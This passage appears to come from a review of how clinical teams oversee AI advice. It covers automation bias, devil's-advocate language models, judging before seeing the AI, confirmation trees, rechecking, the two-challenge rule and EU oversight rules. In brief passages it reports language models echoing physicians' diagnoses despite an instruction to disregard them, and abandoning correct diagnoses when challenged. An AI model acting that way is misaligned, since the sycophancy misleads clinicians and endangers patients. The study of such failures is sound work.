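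Clinical teams may find bias harder to notice than the COMPAS groups did. Every defendant's profile listed their race, so a group member could ask whether race was affecting the decision. A tumour board discusses one patient at a time, and a recommendation for milder treatment can look reasonable for each older patient. The bias may become noticeable only when someone compares a year's decisions across age groups.

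Bias could also enter before a team meets. In *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*, Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) discuss using AI to choose which professionals should care for a patient. They warn that a system trained on historical data could reproduce structural biases in who is on a team and who has authority within it. If an AI called in a specialist less often for some patients, those patients' teams would more often lack someone who might notice a mistake. They also note that little empirical research exists on using AI to organise teams, so this too is only a possibility.

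Researchers could use data from the London screening study to test for amplification without a new trial. If the records include the women's age and ethnicity, researchers could calculate how many cancers the human readers, the AI and the two together missed in each group. However, the study probably includes too few cancers for precise estimates in small ethnic groups.

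## Tests of ways to keep a team's review critical

A hospital that wants its teams to catch an AI's mistakes can appoint someone to object, have clinicians record their own judgement first, keep those judgements separate, or train staff to press a concern. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 24 proposed making the AI explain its answers, 14 proposed better training and 11 proposed ways to contest or override the AI. These counts don't measure whether the proposals work. Most tests so far have involved online volunteers or clinicians working alone.

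| Remedy | What it should prevent | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned objector | Early agreement with the AI or the majority | Groups of online volunteers |
| Own judgement first | Copying the AI's answer | Physicians working alone; one small tumour-board study with no comparison group |
| Separate judgements, with a second person only for disagreements | Deference and group pressure | Nobody live: researchers recombined individuals' answers, though some screening procedures are similar |
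| Two-challenge rule | Silence in front of colleagues | Clinical teams learn it for human disagreements, but trials with AI output are lacking |

### An assigned objector

A devil's advocate is someone a group asks to argue against the position it favours, so that members hear the opposing case even if nobody believes it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* that earlier research found this can improve a group's decisions, especially when the advocate asks open questions instead of stating a contrary opinion.

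Research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and others suggests that assigned objectors are less effective than people who really disagree. Someone playing a part may argue without conviction and may worry about being less accepted by the group. If the chair tells a junior doctor to attack the consultant's plan, the doctor could well have this worry, even if everyone knows it is only a role.

A pathologist's sincere objection is also evidence of an error, because she objects only when she thinks the diagnosis is wrong. An assigned objector speaks up whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so the objection can help only by making the others look at the case again.

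Chiang and colleagues gave the role of objector to a language model, which faces no consequences for objecting. They recruited 350 people online and had them predict, in 120 groups of two or three, whether defendants would reoffend, as in the COMPAS experiment. This time, each member recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's, and the group's decision was the majority of its members' final predictions.

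The researchers deliberately trained the AI without any Black defendants who had few earlier crimes. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants first practised on eight cases, none of which involved a Black defendant with few earlier crimes.

Some groups had no advocate. The others had one of four versions, all built on GPT-3.5, a model since superseded. The advocate challenged either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion. The non-interactive versions posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterward. The interactive versions followed the chat and questioned members whenever they argued for the position the advocate opposed.

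Only the interactive advocate that challenged the AI made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about half an extra correct decision in eight cases. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With four versions tested, the chance that at least one would pass that threshold by luck was as high as one in five. The study is worth repeating, but its evidence is too weak to justify a hospital procedure.

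No version of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The gain in accuracy came mainly from the kinds of defendants included in the AI's training data. Chiang and colleagues point out that the advocate had the AI's prediction but no information about the gap in its training data. A clinical version might therefore need information about which patients were rare in the AI's training data.

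Challenging the majority had no clear effect on how groups used the AI. The researchers suggest that the model's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that members felt less confident and became less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged the AI.

In the chat logs, the interactive advocate sometimes helped by inviting particular members to explain their views, and it reminded one group that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile. But it could also be irritating, repeating itself and asking about facts that were not in the profile. Some participants decided to ignore it, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

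The groups that made the most accurate decisions felt the least successful. Members who had faced the interactive advocate against the AI rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for those who had faced the non-interactive version. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. Their discussions were about 200 words longer, but they did not report a significantly heavier workload. A hospital that chose between these versions by staff preference might reject the most accurate one.

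An advocate that always opposes the AI would also be wrong more often in a hospital than it was in this experiment. The AI was right in about 56% of the cases, so the advocate argued for the wrong answer in those cases. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the advocate would be wrong 95% of the time. A tumour board with a minute and a half per patient would soon stop listening to it. The board might also abandon some correct answers, much as people with a divided panel of AIs accepted less good advice as well as less bad advice. Using the advocate only for uncertain or high-risk cases could reduce both problems, but that needs to be tested separately.

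### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

A clinician who writes down her diagnosis before seeing the AI's cannot have copied it, and the record shows if she then changes her mind. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with its reverse in the *From Tool to Teammate* trial.

The 70 physicians, 39 of them still in training, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those in the clinician-first arm diagnosed each case with ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their answers into a customised version of GPT-4. The system gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and criticised each proposed diagnosis. The physicians could then revise their answers. Those in the AI-first arm saw the system's analysis before giving their own.

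As described earlier, the order made no significant difference to overall scores, although AI-first physicians did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference ran from 1.7 percentage points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. Committing to an answer first may therefore lower physicians' scores modestly when the AI is accurate.

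In the clinician-first arm, physicians' scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they read the AI's analysis. The same comparison isn't possible for the AI-first arm, because nobody knows what those physicians would have answered alone. A hospital that recorded clinicians' judgements before they saw the AI's analysis could make this comparison whenever the correct diagnosis later became known.

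In the trial's clinician-first arm, physicians gave the AI their answers before it analysed the case, and it sometimes followed them despite an instruction to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each arm, the AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. Physicians in the two arms wrote their lists under different conditions, which may explain part of the gap, but Lopez and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models a clinician's list. A team should therefore record its view where the AI cannot read it.

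Recording an answer first takes some time. Clinician-first physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case and AI-first physicians spent 631, but the difference was not significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six clinician-first participants who had not followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds per patient would double the length of a tumour board's average discussion, but members could avoid this by sending in their judgements before the meeting.

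The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it cannot show whether writing an answer first protects clinicians from an AI's errors. Hedman's participants had all judged the eardrum photographs first, and they still gave up about half of their right answers after wrong advice. In the puzzle experiment, teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's were better at keeping right answers but also kept more wrong ones.

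Separate written judgements would also help junior members of a clinical team raise doubts. A registrar could record a doubt before the senior surgeon speaks, without having to contradict her, and the chair could then ask about it even if the registrar says nothing. The Mainz tumour board recorded a joint decision before it saw the AI's output, so the AI could not influence that decision, but members could still influence one another.

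### Keeping the judgements separate

Berger and colleagues tested the hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice*. This method gives clinicians no chance to defer. A clinician and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case independently, and that judgement decides between the two answers.

Suppose each clinician is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent. With two possible answers, the tree is right with probability

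*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second clinician agrees with that one. If each of the three is right 80% of the time, the terms are 64%, 12.8% and 12.8%, which add up to 89.6%. A majority vote of three independent judges is equally accurate, but the tree uses the second clinician in only 32% of cases.

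Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. They used ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets covered skin cancer or colonoscopy, and the other six covered tasks such as spotting fake videos or predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

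In 16 further comparisons, the AI also gave some explanation of its answers. The tree did better in 11 of them, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of recognising fake hotel reviews. People working unaided were right only 51% of the time on this task, so a second person's answer was little better than chance.

The tree succeeds mainly by reducing under-reliance on the AI. People who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time, perhaps because they had to give up their own. A second person with no answer to defend sided with the correct AI 71% of the time. The tree makes fewer errors overall but lets more of the AI's errors through. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice.

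The tree's advantage was 10.4 points when the AI was right, which was in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses from cases where it was wrong. If both differences stayed the same for other AIs, the tree would be the better choice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. A hospital might still prefer ordinary advice if the AI's rare errors did much more harm than its correct advice did good.

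A second opinion was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled clinicians for second opinions. Compared with receiving AI advice, average performers gained 9.7 points in the tree when a high performer settled the disagreements and lost 3.3 points when a low performer did.

The researchers combined answers that people had already given while working alone, so nobody settled a disagreement. In a hospital, the second clinician would know that the case was disputed and might guess which answer was the AI's. The arbitrators in the London screening study knew both of these things, and they dismissed correct AI flags on cancers diagnosed later about as readily as false alarms.

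The tree also involves no discussion. That protects a junior doctor from pressure to conform, but it means the nurse cannot mention something that only she noticed. The tree suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, better than a choice among several cancer treatments. Researchers have tested a breast-screening workflow with almost the same rule on past images. It adds a second reader only when the first reader and the AI disagree.

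### Rechecking some of the agreed cases

Under the tree, nobody reviews an error that the first clinician and the AI share. In the ten datasets, the clinician and the AI agreed in about two-thirds of cases and were wrong in roughly 15% of those, so about one case in ten ended with an unreviewed error.

A hospital could also send the second clinician a sample of agreed cases, mixed with the disputed ones so that she would not know which were which. She could then judge each case on its merits instead of assuming that someone had found a problem.

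The following numbers are invented. A service handles 10,000 cases a year. The first clinician and the AI agree on 8,000 of them and are wrong about 320, or 4%. A second clinician can recheck 400 of the agreed cases but recognises only half of the errors among them, because shared errors tend to occur in difficult cases. Of the agreed cases, 1,000 have a warning sign, such as a poor image or an uncertain AI score, and these contain half of the 320 errors.

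| Which 400 cases the service rechecks | Shared errors among them | Errors found | Rechecks per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 16 | 8 | 50 |
| Only cases with a warning sign | 64 | 32 | 12.5 |
| 200 at random, 200 with a warning sign | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The random sample would correct only 8 of the 320 errors, so its main use is to estimate how common errors are. The estimate would be too low, because the second clinician misses half of the errors in the sample. Biopsies or later diagnoses could reveal more of the 16 errors in the sample. If they revealed all of them, the service would estimate that 4% of its agreed answers were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 6.4%.

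The service could compare this estimate with the rate expected if the clinician and the AI made errors independently. If they are equally accurate, each is right about 87% of the time in this invented example, and only 2.3% of their agreed answers would then be wrong if their errors were independent. A sample of 400 would therefore be just large enough to suggest that they share errors.

Rechecking cases with a warning sign finds four times as many errors, but it cannot show how often cases without one are wrong. Splitting the sample between the two groups keeps part of each benefit. It also protects the service if the warning signs turn out to be a poor guide.

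The second clinician will also disagree with some correct answers. If she disputes 5% of them, the random sample produces 19 false disputes along with its 8 real errors, and someone has to settle all 27. The patients benefit only if someone settles the disputes before the service acts on the result.

Rechecking might also make the first clinician more careful, since any agreed case could be reviewed again. Older experiments on accountability give some reason to expect this, because groups made better decisions when they expected to answer for them. This is still a proposal, and hospitals would have to test it.

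### Two challenges before giving way

The two-challenge rule is meant to help people who notice a problem but hesitate to mention it. It comes from TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork training programme that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality developed. Anyone with a safety concern must voice it at least twice, then take it further if nobody acknowledges it. Because the rule requires a nurse to repeat her objection, she may find it easier to contradict a consultant.

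In the earlier example of three clinicians, those who noticed an AI's error spoke up 40% of the time, and the team heard an objection in 32% of cases. If the rule raised the chance of speaking up to 80%, the team would hear an objection in 56% of cases. Even if everyone who noticed an error spoke up, about a third of errors would pass without an objection, because the rule does not help anyone notice them.

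Yuh and colleagues propose applying the rule to AI output, so that questioning an algorithm becomes as routine as questioning a senior colleague's plan. In one of their teaching cases, a nurse notices that a risk score consistently rates patients from one demographic group at lower risk of readmission, which directs follow-up resources to other patients. Her colleagues may be unable to answer her because none of them built the score, so a concern like this has to reach whoever governs the hospital's AI systems.

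Language models pose a different problem because they reply when challenged. A doctor who challenges one twice may lead it to abandon a correct diagnosis, as the scripted clinician nearly always did with GPT-4o in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. Doctors should therefore challenge the colleagues who rely on the output, and the team should settle the question by rechecking the patient's images, tests and history.

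Yuh and colleagues present an argument and a teaching plan but do not report a trial. They call for controlled simulation studies and suggest starting with sepsis response teams and cancer case conferences. One proposed exercise is a case conference with an AI-generated report that contains an invented finding. Assessors would rate the team's performance and review its decisions to override the AI. Such a test should also include accurate reports, because otherwise a team that challenged everything would appear to do well.

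Earlier attempts to train people out of automation bias have had limited success. Training reduced some errors among students on a simulated flight but did not help professional aircrews, and the physicians in Qazi's trial still did worse when given wrong advice, despite a 20-hour course on language models. Those programmes taught people that an automated system can be wrong, or how to check it. The two-challenge rule could still help because it teaches people what to do after they find a mistake.

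### Official rules and the reviewing clinician

Regulators often rely on a simpler safeguard, in which a clinician reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In *Clinician in the loop*, a May 2026 *BMJ* critique, David Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this.

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider of a high-risk AI system must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations. The provider must also help them keep in mind that people may follow such a system automatically or trust it too much. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

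The requirements do not yet apply to medical devices because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, they will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants.

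Awareness of automation bias seems to help, but not enough. Vicente and Matute reported in 2026 that warnings about AI errors made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. In the flight simulation, students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer false instructions than other students, but they still followed more than 40% of them.

A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also warns that a duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. A manufacturer can explain automation bias in its manual, but it doesn't control how many patients a tumour board discusses in an hour or whether the chair announces the AI's answer first.

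Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that clinician review shifts responsibility for an AI's safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's opinion, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify and document her decision, and she risks a lawsuit if the AI was right. In their view, clinician review rests on a "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect the errors of complex systems.

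In their commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) also warn against depending on human watchfulness and recommend designs that support it. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to a cursory approval.

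Data from Berger and colleagues allow a rough test of the assumption. On the most favourable reading, people started with the right answer in about 57% of the cases that the AI got wrong and kept it 80% of the time after seeing the AI's advice, so they caught about 45% of the AI's errors. Only four of the ten datasets were medical, and no participant was responsible for a real patient. But the physicians and students in Hedman's study did no better on the photographs with wrong advice.

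The same data give hospitals a reason to keep the reviewing clinician. Seeing the AI's advice made people about 5 points more accurate when it was right and about 5 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people made better decisions with its advice than without it. A clinician's review can be worthwhile even if it is not the failsafe that the rules assume.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets out four conditions for effective review. The clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical way to intervene. These conditions are harder to meet in a team, because they may be split among different people. On a ward round, the resident may understand the software best, the nurse may have had the most time with the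 patient, and only the consultant may be able to change the plan.
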